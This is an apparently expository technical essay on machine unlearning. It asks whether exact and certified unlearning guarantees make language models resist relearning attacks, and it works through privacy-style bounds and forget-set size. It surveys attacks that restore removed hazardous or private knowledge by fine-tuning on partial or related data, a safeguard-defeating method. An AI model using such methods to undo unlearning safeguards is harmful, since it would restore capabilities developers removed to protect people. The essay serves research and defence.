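# Whether exact and certified unlearning guarantees imply resistance to relearning

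## What do exact and certified unlearning promise, and what would unrecoverable mean?

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training data from a trained model. It grew out of privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reports that machine-learning researchers often take this right to cover trained models as well, though this reading is still debated. Deleting a whole model to erase one person among thousands would be drastic, so researchers looked for ways to remove one person's data and keep the rest. Model owners may now also want to remove poisoned or copyrighted data, and developers of language models want to remove hazardous knowledge, such as virology that could help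 someone build a weapon.

These aims call for different standards. A person who asks a company to erase a photograph wants the model to be as if it had never been trained on the photograph. A laboratory that publishes a model's weights (the numbers set during training, which anyone who downloads them can change) wants to prevent anyone from restoring the hazardous knowledge it removed. Exact and certified unlearning are mathematical guarantees of sameness. Whether a model that meets them also resists attempts to restore what the developer deleted depends on what the guarantees compare.

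### The retrained model as reference

D denotes the full training set, F the forget set (the training data whose influence must be removed), and D\F the retained data, which is everything in D outside F. A retrained model is trained from scratch on D\F alone. Every unlearning guarantee uses it as the reference because data that never entered training cannot have shaped the weights. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a developer trains a text generator without any pages from some web domain, so nothing on that domain has affected its parameters.

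Retraining is also the obvious way to carry out a deletion request, but it is far too expensive to repeat for every request to a large model. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) point out in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* that owners of a deployed model often no longer hold the complete training corpus. Unlearning methods therefore start from the existing model and try to reach the same result with less compute.

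Retraining on the same data does not always produce the same model, because training usually starts from random weights and takes the data in a random order. A guarantee therefore has to compare the probability distribution over models that retraining produces with the one that the unlearning procedure produces.

Exact unlearning requires the unlearned model U and the retrained model R, both random, to have the same distribution. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, write this condition as L(U) = L(R), where L denotes the distribution over model parameters, and require it to hold for every training set D and every forget set F within D. Retraining satisfies the condition trivially. Some procedures satisfy it with less computation, for instance by splitting the training data into pieces in advance, so that after a deletion the developer retrains only the part of the model trained on the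 deleted item. Bogen and colleagues avoid the word "exact" for such methods because readers may take it to mean that the methods can perfectly unlearn anything. The methods remove the effect of specific training items, but not patterns that the model could have learned from other data.

### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning relaxes equality to a provable closeness. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, gave one of the first such definitions, with differential privacy as their model: a theory that limits how much any one record can change the result of a computation. A procedure is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set T of possible models,

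Pr[U ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ T] + δ

Pr[R ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ T] + δ

The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities. Suppose T is the set of models that correctly label one deleted photograph, and 10% of retraining runs end in T. With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.11, so (ignoring δ) at most about 11% of unlearning runs may end in T. With ε = 1 the limit is 27%. With ε = 3 the two inequalities together still allow more than 95%, which is hardly a constraint, so "certified" means little unless ε is known. δ is an additive allowance for rare failures; Guo and colleagues describe it as an upper bound on the probability that the limit set by ε does not hold. When ε and δ are both zero, the definition reduces to exact unlearning, as *The Unseen Threat* (2026) notes.

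Both inequalities matter. A procedure that always returned models that got the photograph wrong would satisfy the upper inequality for this set T, because the left side would be zero. But the lower inequality would become 0.1 ≤ δ, and no sensible certificate has a δ that large. One retrained model in ten gets the picture right, so always failing on it is a trace of the deletion. The guarantee therefore limits excess suppression as well as leftover influence, and a certified model is close to a retrained one in what it lacks and in what it can still do.

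An unlearned model can have nearly the same weights as a model retrained without the deleted example, yet not be close to it in distribution. Guo and colleagues show this with a linear regression in which each training example affects one weight of its own. Training without the example leaves that weight at exactly zero. If an approximate deletion leaves it at a tiny non-zero value, anyone who inspects the weights can still tell that the example was there. Their method removes most of the example's influence with one corrective step and hides the remaining error with random noise added to the loss during the original training.

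The same distinction weakens one criticism of certificates. Alkhatib and colleagues argue that certified closeness to a retrained model supports no claim about behaviour, because a small shift in weights can cause a large shift in outputs. This is true when closeness means distance between weights. But the two inequalities cover every set T, including sets defined by behaviour, such as all models that reproduce a given paragraph. If ε and δ are small, an unlearned model reproduces the paragraph about as often as a retrained one.

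Definitions differ in what they use as R. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) requires only that some "certifying algorithm", run on the retained data, gives a distribution close to that of U. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, compare U with the result of training on the retained data and then running the unlearning procedure with an empty request, which lets them handle deterministic training methods. With this looser reference, a procedure that ignored its input and always returned the same useless model would pass, so Radić and colleagues also require that an empty request leave a model nearly unchanged. In each version, "certified" refers to a proof about the procedure, which tests of a finished model cannot establish.

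### Uncertified unlearning

Most of what developers call unlearning in language models comes with no such proof. Certified methods rest on mathematical assumptions about the model and its training. Bogen and colleagues observe that nearly all of these methods were designed for classifiers and similar systems and do not carry over directly to models that generate text.

Yoon and colleagues sort the language-model methods by what they do. Some train the model to assign low probability to certain text, for example by gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set. Others scramble the model's internal activations on a chosen topic. The best known of these, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the activations on that topic towards a random vector and holds them steady on other text. Still others overwrite particular facts, train the model to refuse,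 or add filters without changing the weights. Any of these methods may be useful, but Yoon and colleagues would keep the word "unlearning" for procedures that aim to match retraining on D\F and use other names for the rest. "Uncertified unlearning" is a broader label for any procedure that aims to match the retrained model or suppress outputs, without a proof that the result is close to the retrained model.

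Hazardous knowledge is also hard to define, and nobody can say precisely what F contains. A request to remove bomb-making assistance might cover only step-by-step instructions or a good deal of ordinary chemistry, and choosing between them is a policy decision. Researchers therefore tend to measure success by how often the model answers questions wrongly. They usually use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that stand in for hazardous knowledge without containing it. A low score means that the model does not answer the questions correctly in that format, but it is weak evidence that the knowledge has gone.

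### The relearning attack

A relearning attack tests whether further training can restore what unlearning removed. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that begins after a developer has run an unlearning procedure on a trained model and confirmed that the model no longer answers certain questions. The attacker gets access to the unlearned model, either by downloading its weights or through a paid service that fine-tunes a model (continues its training) on a customer's data. The attacker does not have the original model or, in the paper's setting, the whole forget set. The attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on some text and asks the questions again. The attack succeeds if the answers return. The attack budget is the amount of data, training steps and compute the attacker is allowed.

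If the attacker fine-tunes on the forget set itself, or on a corpus that stands in for it, recovery may just be ordinary learning. To rule this out, Hu and colleagues gave the attacker only part of the forget set. In one experiment they fine-tuned a model on Harry Potter text, unlearned the text, and then relearned on passages from which they had cut every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". The model produced the name again. Success rates exceeded 70% after light unlearning and fell as unlearning went further. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied the same idea to facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They fine-tuned on four fifths of the facts and tested on the remaining fifth. For every method they tried on knowledge from pretraining, they recovered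 at least 88% of the model's pre-unlearning accuracy.

The relearning text can also be only related to the forgotten material, or unrelated to it. Hu and colleagues used public articles on medical topics. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) compares three sources under the same small budget of 200 steps: harmless virology and biology papers, a small piece of the hazardous corpus, and WikiText, a collection of general Wikipedia articles. No unlearning method in the comparison was robust. The paper's own method held up best against WikiText but did not withstand the virology and biology papers.

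Scoring also needs some caution. The simplest measure is accuracy on the removed material after the attack minus accuracy just before it. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a gain of about 0.27 for RMU. Some other unlearned versions of the model regained very little because unlearning had wrecked their general abilities, so a small gain alone doesn't show that a method produced a useful model that resists relearning.

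### Two meanings of "unrecoverable"

Deeb and Roger point out that if an attack restores the removed answers after 200 steps, the step count alone cannot show whether the information was still in the weights or the attacker taught it again. The count needs a baseline for comparison, and there are two candidates.

One baseline is a model retrained without the forget set and put under the same attack. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) call an unlearning method tamper-resistant if relearning raises accuracy on the forget set no more than learning the same examples for the first time would. To test this, they fine-tune an unlearned model and a retrained model on the retained data plus a few forget-set examples, then score both on the held-out forget-set examples. The unlearned model should not score higher. They worked with small image classifiers, for which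 retraining was feasible, and found that many uncertified methods failed the test even when the attacker used only the retained data. This standard is relative unrecoverability, meaning that the unlearned model regains the removed content no more easily than the retrained model acquires it. It sets no minimum difficulty, so if a retrained model picks up the content from ten examples, an unlearned model may do so too and still meet the standard.

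The other candidate is a fixed threshold, which comes from work on hazardous knowledge in open-weight models, the kind anyone can download. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, assume an attacker with full access to the weights but limited compute, for instance enough for 500 steps of fine-tuning. A safeguard counts as tamper-resistant if the model keeps its general abilities and its error on the hazardous questions stays high after a broad range of strong attacks. They exclude attackers who could use a significant fraction of the original training compute, since those attackers could train their own model. Later researchers found their method fragile, but the standard does not depend on it. The definition does not refer to a retrained model. Absolute unrecoverability means that no attack within a stated compute limit brings performance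 on the removed content above a stated level.

Later work varies the attacker's budget and the measure of resistance. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, allowed the attacker 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of biology text (a token is a word or a piece of one). They tested filtered models, which are trained on a corpus after a word list or classifier has removed a topic, and which are as close to retrained models as the filter's errors permit. *DETER* (2026) measures tokens to parity, the number of fine-tuning tokens a model needs to match the loss, on the target subject, of a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, count the updates until the attacker's loss falls below a set value, and insist that a certificate of resistance must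 hold for the fastest attack in the family it claims to cover.

The guarantees of the earlier sections of theory speak only to the comparison with retraining.

Exact unlearning delivers relative unrecoverability, and certified unlearning delivers it up to the slack in ε and δ, because fine-tuning cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. Neither guarantee limits how fast the retrained model itself can learn. Bogen and colleagues note that a model trained without one copyrighted picture of Spiderman may still draw something that looks like him, and a model trained without a set of virology papers can still build on the rest of its biology knowledge when an attacker supplies the missing papers. Rosati and colleagues construct a model that formally contains no information about the removed task, and recover the task in a single training step. For most capabilities, then, a model can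 meet the strictest unlearning guarantee and still fall well short of absolute unrecoverability.

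## Does a certified model relearn faster than a retrained one?

A certified model can relearn faster than a retrained one only to the extent that ε and δ allow. Fine-tuning a released model is a calculation on its weights, so the post-processing property of differential privacy applies. If two random outputs are hard to tell apart, the results of any calculation on them are at least as hard to tell apart, as long as the calculation uses no other information about how the developer made them. This limits how much more often a relearning attack can succeed on a certified model than on a retrained one.

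### The attack as a function of the weights

Suppose an attacker has a fixed recipe: download the model, fine-tune it for 500 steps on certain documents, ask it a list of questions, and call the attack a success if accuracy passes 60%. If the recipe involves no randomness, the weights alone decide the result, and the models on which the attack succeeds form a set T. Let p_r be the probability that a retrained model R falls in T, and p_u the probability that an unlearned model U does. The certificate holds for every set of models, so it holds for this one:

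p_u = Pr[U ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ T] + δ = e^ε · p_r + δ

Wu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning*, give this argument for any deterministic function of the model. In their setting, several devices train a model together without a central server. When one asks for its data to be deleted, the others afterwards fine-tune on the retained data to recover accuracy. Wu and colleagues needed to show that this fine-tuning would not invalidate the certificate. The algebra is the same regardless of who does the fine-tuning or why.

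Real fine-tuning is random because the data arrive in a random order. For any fixed seed, the attack succeeds on a particular set of models, and the inequality holds for that set with the same ε and δ. Averaging over seeds then gives the same inequality for random fine-tuning. *The Unseen Threat* states the property for both deterministic and randomised functions. It also lists relearning time, the number of training epochs a model needs to learn the forget set again, among the functions a tester might apply to a model.

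The argument also applies to speed. For every n, the models on which the attack succeeds within n steps form a set, so the limit applies at every point of the attack. Adding up these limits shows that, if the attacker gives up after N steps, the average number of steps spent on a certified model is at least e^(−ε) times (the average for a retrained model minus δN). Suppose an attacker who stops after 10,000 steps spends an average of 1,000 on retrained models. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the average for certified models must be at least about 368. A certified model can therefore relearn somewhat faster than a retrained one, but the certificate limits how much faster.

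### What the attacker may do

The proof holds for any number of steps, any optimiser and learning rate, and any attack data. The attack data can include the whole forget set because the certificate holds for each particular D and F, and the set T can depend on both. An attacker who fine-tunes on every deleted document will probably succeed, but would succeed about as often with a model never trained on them.

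The guarantee also holds against an attacker who adapts, for example by inspecting the weights, trying a hundred relearning recipes and keeping the best result. This whole procedure is still one function of the weights, so repeated attempts on a single release do not weaken the guarantee, and p_r is the probability that the whole procedure succeeds on a retrained model. The guarantee does assume that the attacker has nothing else that depends on how the developer made the model, such as the weights from before unlearning.

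The inequality also depends on which model is used as R. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) defines R as the model produced by retraining on D\F and then applying the same noisy unlearning step. Wu and colleagues define their certificate against plain retraining, but their proof compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has the same noise added. In both cases, p_r refers to the noisy retrained model. An attack may succeed more or less often on that model than on an ordinary retrained one, and the certificate does not limit the difference.

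*The Unseen Threat* presents an apparent counterexample. It tests models on copies of deleted images with changes too small for a person to notice. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, more than 7% of the deleted images had altered copies that unlearned models still classified correctly but retrained models did not. The paper calls this residual knowledge and argues that it can occur even when unlearning is certified.

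Its theory does not contradict the post-processing property, though. The main proposition concerns individual models drawn from the two distributions, and allows the ratio of probabilities to exceed e^(2ε) for some of them. The chance of drawing such a model is 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)), or about 3 in 100,000 at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The paper also assumes that exact unlearning makes the two models agree on every input, but models drawn from the same distribution can disagree, as two retraining runs with different seeds will on some images. A difference between one unlearned model and one retrained model is therefore weak evidence of leftover influence, and testers need to compare several of each.

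### Strength and weakness both carry over

The models on which an attack fails also form a set, so the certificate limits failure too:

1 − p_u ≤ e^ε · (1 − p_r) + δ

Both inequalities also hold with U and R swapped, and the four inequalities together limit p_u to a range. The table shows this range for δ = 0.00001.

| Success on the retrained model (p_r) | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
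| 0.02 | 0.018 to 0.022 | 0.007 to 0.054 | 0.001 to 0.402 |
| 0.30 | 0.271 to 0.332 | 0.110 to 0.742 | 0.015 to 0.965 |
| 0.90 | 0.889 to 0.910 | 0.728 to 0.963 | 0.045 to 0.995 |

At ε = 1, an attack that works on 2% of retrained models works on at most 5.4% of certified ones. An attack that works on 90% of retrained models fails on 10% of them, so it must fail on between 3.7% and 27.2% of certified models. It therefore works on between 72.8% and 96.3% of them.

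A certified model with a small ε therefore resists relearning about as well as the retrained model does. If a short fine-tuning run restores the removed capability in the retrained model, a run of about the same length must restore it in the certified model. A developer who wants more resistance than retraining gives has to accept a larger ε or give up the certificate.

Auditors can also use the inequality to catch a false certificate. Suppose a developer claims ε = 1 and an attack succeeds on 2% of retrained models. If the same attack succeeds on 30% of the unlearned models, over enough runs to rule out chance, the proof or the code must contain an error. Similar success rates would not prove the certificate correct, since a different attack might succeed at very different rates on the two sets of models.

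### The largest gap any test can find

At ε = 1 the range is narrow when p_r is close to 0 or 1 and very wide in between. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, derive a single number for the worst case. They treat an attacker as someone who receives a model and must decide whether it came from unlearning or from retraining. Such a person can make two kinds of mistake, and the certificate prevents both error rates from being small at once: their sum is at least (2 − 2δ)/(e^ε + 1). It follows that no test can give a positive answer on unlearned and retrained models at rates that differ by more than

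τ = 1 − (2 − 2δ)/(e^ε + 1)

Checking whether the relearning attack succeeded is such a test, so τ also limits the gap between p_u and p_r. At ε = 0.1, τ is about 0.05. At ε = 1, which privacy researchers usually consider strict, it is about 0.46, so an attack that works on 27% of retrained models could work on 73% of certified ones.

Tu and colleagues use this result to analyse a different contest, modelled on the games that cryptographers use to define security. A dataset is split at random into retained data, a forget set and a test set of the same size as the forget set. A challenger trains a model on the retained data and the forget set, then unlearns the forget set. An adversary receives the unlearned model and samples that come either all from the forget set or all from the test set, and has to guess which. This is membership inference, which means working out whether particular items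 were in the training data. The adversary's advantage is the difference between how often it guesses "forget set" when the samples come from the forget set and how often it does so when they come from the test set, averaged over all possible splits.

Averaged over splits, an adversary's advantage against a retrained model is exactly zero. The retrained model has seen neither the forget set nor the test set, so swapping the two leaves it unchanged, and any bias in the adversary's guesses cancels out. The paper shows that with two arbitrary overlapping splits, an adversary can win every time against a retrained model without looking at it, by using a memorised list of which items belong to which set.

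For certified unlearning, they prove that no adversary's advantage exceeds 2τ. The factor of two appears because the proof turns each adversary into two tests, one using forget-set samples and one using test samples, and adds their bounds. The combined bound is weak at ordinary settings. It is 0.92 at ε = 1, and above ε ≈ 1.1 it exceeds 1, the maximum possible advantage, so it excludes no adversary.

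Their experiments are far beyond that point. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with differential privacy at ε = 50, 150 and 600, then applied various unlearning methods or none. Their score is one minus the best advantage that their attacks achieved. With no unlearning, it fell from 0.972 at ε = 50 to 0.932 at ε = 600, and to 0.587 without privacy, while retraining stayed above 0.99. The trend agrees with the theorem, but the theorem rules nothing out at these values, so the high scores must reflect the limits of the attacks. They acknowledge that the model trained without privacy scored as high as 0.587, despite having unlearned nothing, partly because current attacks are not good enough. They ran no relearning attacks, and the bound τ is the part of their paper that is useful for relearning.

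### How the forget set's size spoils the bound

So far ε has described the removal of the whole forget set, but many certificates cover fewer records. A model trained with differential privacy comes with a deletion guarantee for any one record, as *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) notes, so the developer need not do anything when a request to delete one record arrives. The guarantee weakens as the request covers more records. Koloskova and colleagues give the standard conversion, under which a guarantee of (ε, δ) for one record becomes (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ) for k records.

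The multiplier e^ε grows exponentially with the number of records. If ε is 0.1 for one record, the multiplier is about 1.11. For 100 records, ε is 10 and the multiplier is about 22,000, so an attack that worked on one retrained model in 22,000 could work on every unlearned model. The additive term δ also stops being a useful bound, because a δ of 0.00001 for one record becomes about 22 for the group, and a probability can never exceed 1.

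The corpus of biology papers used for unlearning with the WMDP benchmark holds far more than 100 documents. For a forget set of 24,000 documents, even if each counted as a single record, an ε of 0.1 per document would add up to 2,400, and the multiplier e^2400 has more than a thousand digits. To keep the total at 1, the developer would need an ε of about 0.00004 per document. The noise this requires would badly damage the model, because in the calculation by Koloskova and colleagues, the variance of the noise during private training grows at least with the square of k.

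The conversion is a worst case, so attacks may still fail at a multiplier of 22,000, but the certificate no longer rules them out. For hazardous knowledge this distinction matters little, because the developer wanted the certificate in order to rule them out. Readers of a claim of "ε = 0.1" therefore need to know whether it refers to one record or to the whole request.

### Certificates for the whole forget set

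Differential privacy has to protect every record before anyone knows which ones people will want removed, while an unlearning procedure is given F and can use the retained data. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* finds that full access to the data allows a deletion guarantee with less noise than differential privacy needs. With only the trained model and the deletion request, unlearning cannot fundamentally improve on differential privacy in the worst case.

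Wu and colleagues certify the whole deletion request at once. Like Guo and colleagues, they correct the weights in one step and hide the remaining error with noise. As the deleted fraction grows, ε stays fixed and the noise increases. Its standard deviation rises with the square of that fraction, so deleting ten times as much data takes a hundred times the noise. The proof also requires a loss function with a single lowest point, which rules out neural networks.

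Koloskova and colleagues remove size from the calculation entirely. They first shrink the weights until their overall length is at most C₀. Whatever the forget set was, the original model and the retrained model now lie within 2C₀ of each other. They then fine-tune on the retained data for T steps, limiting each gradient to length C₁ and adding fresh random noise every time. The clipping limits how far apart the two training runs can move, and the noise gradually hides the distance between them. With learning rate γ, the variance of the noise at each step is

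σ² = 9·log(1/δ)·(C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T)

The number of deleted records does not appear in this formula. In the experiments, one certificate with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 covered a random tenth of the training set, about 5,000 images on CIFAR-10. After the method reached the target, the researchers continued with ordinary fine-tuning on the retained data, and the certificate still held by the post-processing argument.

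They also compared noisy fine-tuning with training under differential privacy and converting the guarantee to cover the whole forget set. Both methods trained only a small network on top of a frozen image model pretrained on public data. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, noisy fine-tuning reached 60% accuracy in 32 epochs, and retraining took 34. The privately trained model never passed 20% in 50 epochs, even with an ε of 50. At that value e^ε is about 5 × 10²¹, so the model would have had no useful guarantee against relearning even if it had been accurate.

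A method whose certified bound ignores the forget set's size cannot guarantee both good accuracy and a saving over retraining. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* points out that the proofs of such bounds hold for any two starting models, including a completely random one. Suppose noisy fine-tuning from the original model is guaranteed to reach good accuracy in T steps. The certificate limits how much the probability of poor accuracy can differ between the original model and a random start, so the random start must usually reach good accuracy in T steps too, which amounts to retraining in T steps. The small saving on CIFAR-100 is an experimental result, and no theorem guarantees it for other models.

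Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, proves a related result: if an unlearning procedure's certificate holds no matter how the developer trained the original model, the procedure makes no real use of that model. Gunn describes such methods as "essentially re-training in disguise". The proof applies the certificate to an algorithm that trains normally, except that it returns a blank model whenever the data contain one particular item, x. Deleting F and x from data that contain x means starting from a blank model, while deleting F from the same data without x means starting from a trained one. Both results must be close to the same reference, which depends only on the remaining data, so they must be close to each other.

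A procedure that makes so little use of the original model can pass on very little of what that model learned from the forget set, which is bad for an attacker. But the developer may end up with a poor model. Gunn warns against relying on certified unlearning for privacy without also analysing whether the resulting model is correct, and the same warning applies to relearning. If the noise destroys both the unlearned model and the reference, the two will be equally hard for an attacker to restore, and the certificate will be valid even though the model is unusable.

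## For what information does the guarantee rule out recovery?

The guarantee effectively rules out recovery of information that an attacker would have almost no chance of recovering from a model retrained without the forgotten data. A certificate limits an attack's success rate on the unlearned model to e^ε times its success rate on the retrained model, plus δ. If ε and δ are small, an attack that almost always fails on the retrained model also almost always fails on the unlearned model, however much compute the attacker has.

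### A random secret

Suppose the training data include a customer's six-digit access code, which a company chose at random from N = 1,000,000 possibilities. The code appears only in the forget set F, and neither the retained data nor any text the attacker has depends on it.

The retrained model never saw the code, so the distribution of its weights would be the same if the code had been different. An attacker can fine-tune it for any number of steps, inspect every weight and try any prompt, and will still name the right code with probability 1/N, averaged over the possible codes. The certificate holds for each possible code, so averaging gives the same kind of limit for the unlearned model:

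Pr[the attack on U reveals the code] ≤ e^ε/N + δ

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the first term is about 0.0000027 and the bound is about 0.000013, or 1 in 79,000. Almost four fifths of the bound comes from δ. The developer would need a δ well below 1/N to bring the bound close to 1/N, the chance of a blind guess. For exact unlearning, the bound is 1/N.

The value of ε matters much less here than it does for most attacks. At ε = 3, an attack that works on 30% of retrained models could work on almost all certified ones, but the chance of revealing the code is still at most about 0.00003. For a random 16-digit number, even ε = 20 gives a bound of about 0.00000005 before δ is added. A certificate too loose to usefully limit recovery of a capability can therefore protect a long random secret, provided that δ is small and ε covers every record containing the secret. Using a noisy retrained model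 as the certificate's reference makes no difference, since that model has not seen the code either.

The limit on an attacker's success rises in proportion to the number of guesses. An attacker who can try 1,000 six-digit codes on a login page succeeds 0.1% of the time with a retrained model and at most about 0.27% of the time with a certified one at ε = 1. The number of targets also matters. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024), a classification of attacks on differentially private systems, considers an attacker who needs to succeed only against the easiest of n targets. Its bound becomes useless once the chance of guessing a single record exceeds 1/(n·e^ε), which is about 0.000037 for 10,000 people and ε = 1. The chance of guessing a random six-digit code (0.000001) is below that threshold, but the chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN (0.0001) is above it. Someone who guesses one PIN for each of 10,000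 people will get at least one right about 63% of the time without access to any model.

People rarely choose codes at random, so the probability of the attacker's best guess must replace 1/N. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023) uses this kind of prior probability to limit how well an attacker can reconstruct training data after differentially private training. If 10% of customers use the same code, the limit at ε = 1 rises to about 27%. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) notes that an attack that recovers only rare values may not violate a bound based on the most likely value, even though it is a serious breach for the people concerned. The paper therefore computes the prior for the particular attack. The same can be done with an unlearning certificate, because it compares the success of each attack on the two models.

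### Where independence fails

The calculation assumes that the information appears only in F, that its value is hard to guess, and that neither the retained data nor the attacker's text provides evidence about it. Actual deletion requests often violate at least one of these assumptions.

Unique personal data come closest to the random code. A phone number in a single deleted post is nearly random, although anyone who knows where its owner lives can guess the area code. A date of birth has perhaps 30,000 plausible values, but the retained data may not be independent of it. A retained post congratulating the person on turning 40 that day reveals the date, and one that mentions only the birth year leaves 365 possibilities. In the second case, the limit on the chance of recovery at ε = 1 is about 0.7%, which is still useful protection.

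A passage from a book does not fit the assumption about guessing, because a retrained language model can predict many of its words from grammar and context. Even so, if the model gave each word of a 40-word passage an average chance of one half, it would produce the exact passage only about once in a trillion attempts, and the certificate's limit would again consist almost entirely of δ. A paraphrase is much easier to produce. If reviews in the retained data quote the passage, it no longer appears only in F, and the retrained model may have memorised it.

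The assumption that the information appears only in F is false for facts reported elsewhere. A developer can delete one article about the founding of the World Health Organization, but many other documents give the year as 1948. The retrained model will still give the correct year, and a certificate with a small ε requires the unlearned model to do so about as often. The developer could add every other mention to F, but would first have to find them all.

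The guarantee does not rule out recovery of a field of knowledge, even if F contains every document on the subject. A model can infer some of the answers from retained data on neighbouring subjects, and the attacker can supply textbooks. Neither source is independent of what the developer removed. A field of knowledge also has no list of N equally likely answers to put in the formula, so the developer has to measure how often attacks succeed on retrained models.

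Unlike a single secret value, a skill such as programming depends on patterns the model learned from the whole corpus, which it can use to solve problems that appear in no document. The information is therefore never confined to F, whichever documents the developer puts there.

### Testing with independent facts

Deeb and Roger use independence to test whether unlearning removes information or only hides it. By their definition, unlearning has removed the answer to a question if the resulting weights have zero mutual information with the answer, meaning that nothing about the answer can be inferred from the weights. For example, if the WHO had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. Deeb and Roger apply the definition only to answers that are practically impossible to work out from general knowledge.

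In their test, the attacker fine-tunes the model on some of the forgotten facts, T, and is scored on others, V, that are independent of T. If unlearning only taught the model to withhold the facts, training it to state T may lead it to state V as well.

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on retained data. T had 628 questions and V had 157. Unlearning used plain text, while the attack and the scoring used multiple-choice questions. They set the unlearning strength so that accuracy on other questions fell by no more than 5%.

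The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after the attack, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. It was at least 88% on each of three sets of facts from pretraining: the years of historical events, general exam questions, and a selection of WMDP questions. On the historical events, the attack still recovered much of the information even when RMU was strong enough to lower accuracy on retained questions to 25%.

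The fourth set contained invented people with random birth years, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. This set has the best control for independence. A model that had never seen the birth years scored at most 31.2% on V after fine-tuning on T, where guessing among the four options would score 25%. After unlearning by gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, so accuracy was also below 35%, close to the control. After RMU, the recovery rate was still high. Deeb and Roger suspect that information learned in a late fine-tuning phase is easier to remove, so tests on such information may overstate how well a method works on knowledge from pretraining.

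The birth-year result also depended on the data. An earlier version of the dataset accidentally gave some names more than one birthday, and the attack recovered information that it could not recover after the researchers fixed the error.

In another experiment, they deliberately hid the birth years in the model. They taught it the years by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half, so the information had to remain in the weights. Accuracy on the forgotten birth years fell to 35%, and the attack brought it back to 83%. Before the attack, this model looked much like one that had never known the answers. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, and revealing T might then not help recover V.

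### Recovering words the attacker did not supply

Hu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with book titles from TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. They trained a small language model, Phi-1.5, on the benchmark and used gradient ascent to unlearn everything about ten authors. The attacker then fine-tuned the model on questions and answers that mentioned only one book by each author, and asked it for the others. One author wrote "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". After unlearning, the model completed the list with "Tensor Law". After 30 steps of fine-tuning on text that mentioned only the first book, it gave the second title. After 48 steps, it had begun to overfit and produced "Promise by the River Algiers".

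The researchers also fine-tuned the original Phi-1.5, which had never been trained on the benchmark, on the same text, and it produced none of the missing titles. The unlearned model succeeded 40% of the time after 30 steps and 20% after 60. The attacker's text was the same in both cases, so it could not have supplied the titles, and the unlearned model must have kept a trace of them from its earlier training. A certificate with ε = 1 would rule out such a gap if retrained models also scored zero.

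The comparison is imperfect because the control model had not seen the benchmark's other authors. A retrained model would have, and might have learned from them what sort of titles to expect. This is unlikely to explain exact recovery of a title, but the test covered only ten authors. The experiment in which fine-tuning brought back "Hermione Granger" is weaker evidence of this kind. The name appears all over the web, so a Llama model had probably learned it in pretraining and would still know it if retrained without one collection of Harry Potter text.

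Hu and colleagues suggest that such recovery happens because most unlearning methods for language models reduce the probability of each word given the words before it, but can leave the link between two words intact. They tested this with a model that had memorised lists of common first names in which "Anthony Mark" recurred. After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then fine-tuned it on text that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". The model recovered the missing name more easily when the original training had linked the two names more strongly. If the pair had appeared seven times in each list, the model produced it for all 100 test prompts after 17 steps. With three appearances it did so 23% of the time, and with one appearance never.

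### What later tests found

Later researchers have questioned whether the test facts are independent and why unrelated text can bring them back. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the fictional authors in TOFU. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which predates the benchmark, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on the rest. Accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly, even though the fictional authors are unrelated and learning about some should have taught the model nothing about the others. The questions must share patterns that help a model choose an answer. A rise in multiple-choice accuracy on this benchmark is therefore poor evidence of leftover knowledge unless a model that never saw the forget set does not show the same rise. Exact titles and names are better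 tests because a model is unlikely to produce them from such patterns alone.

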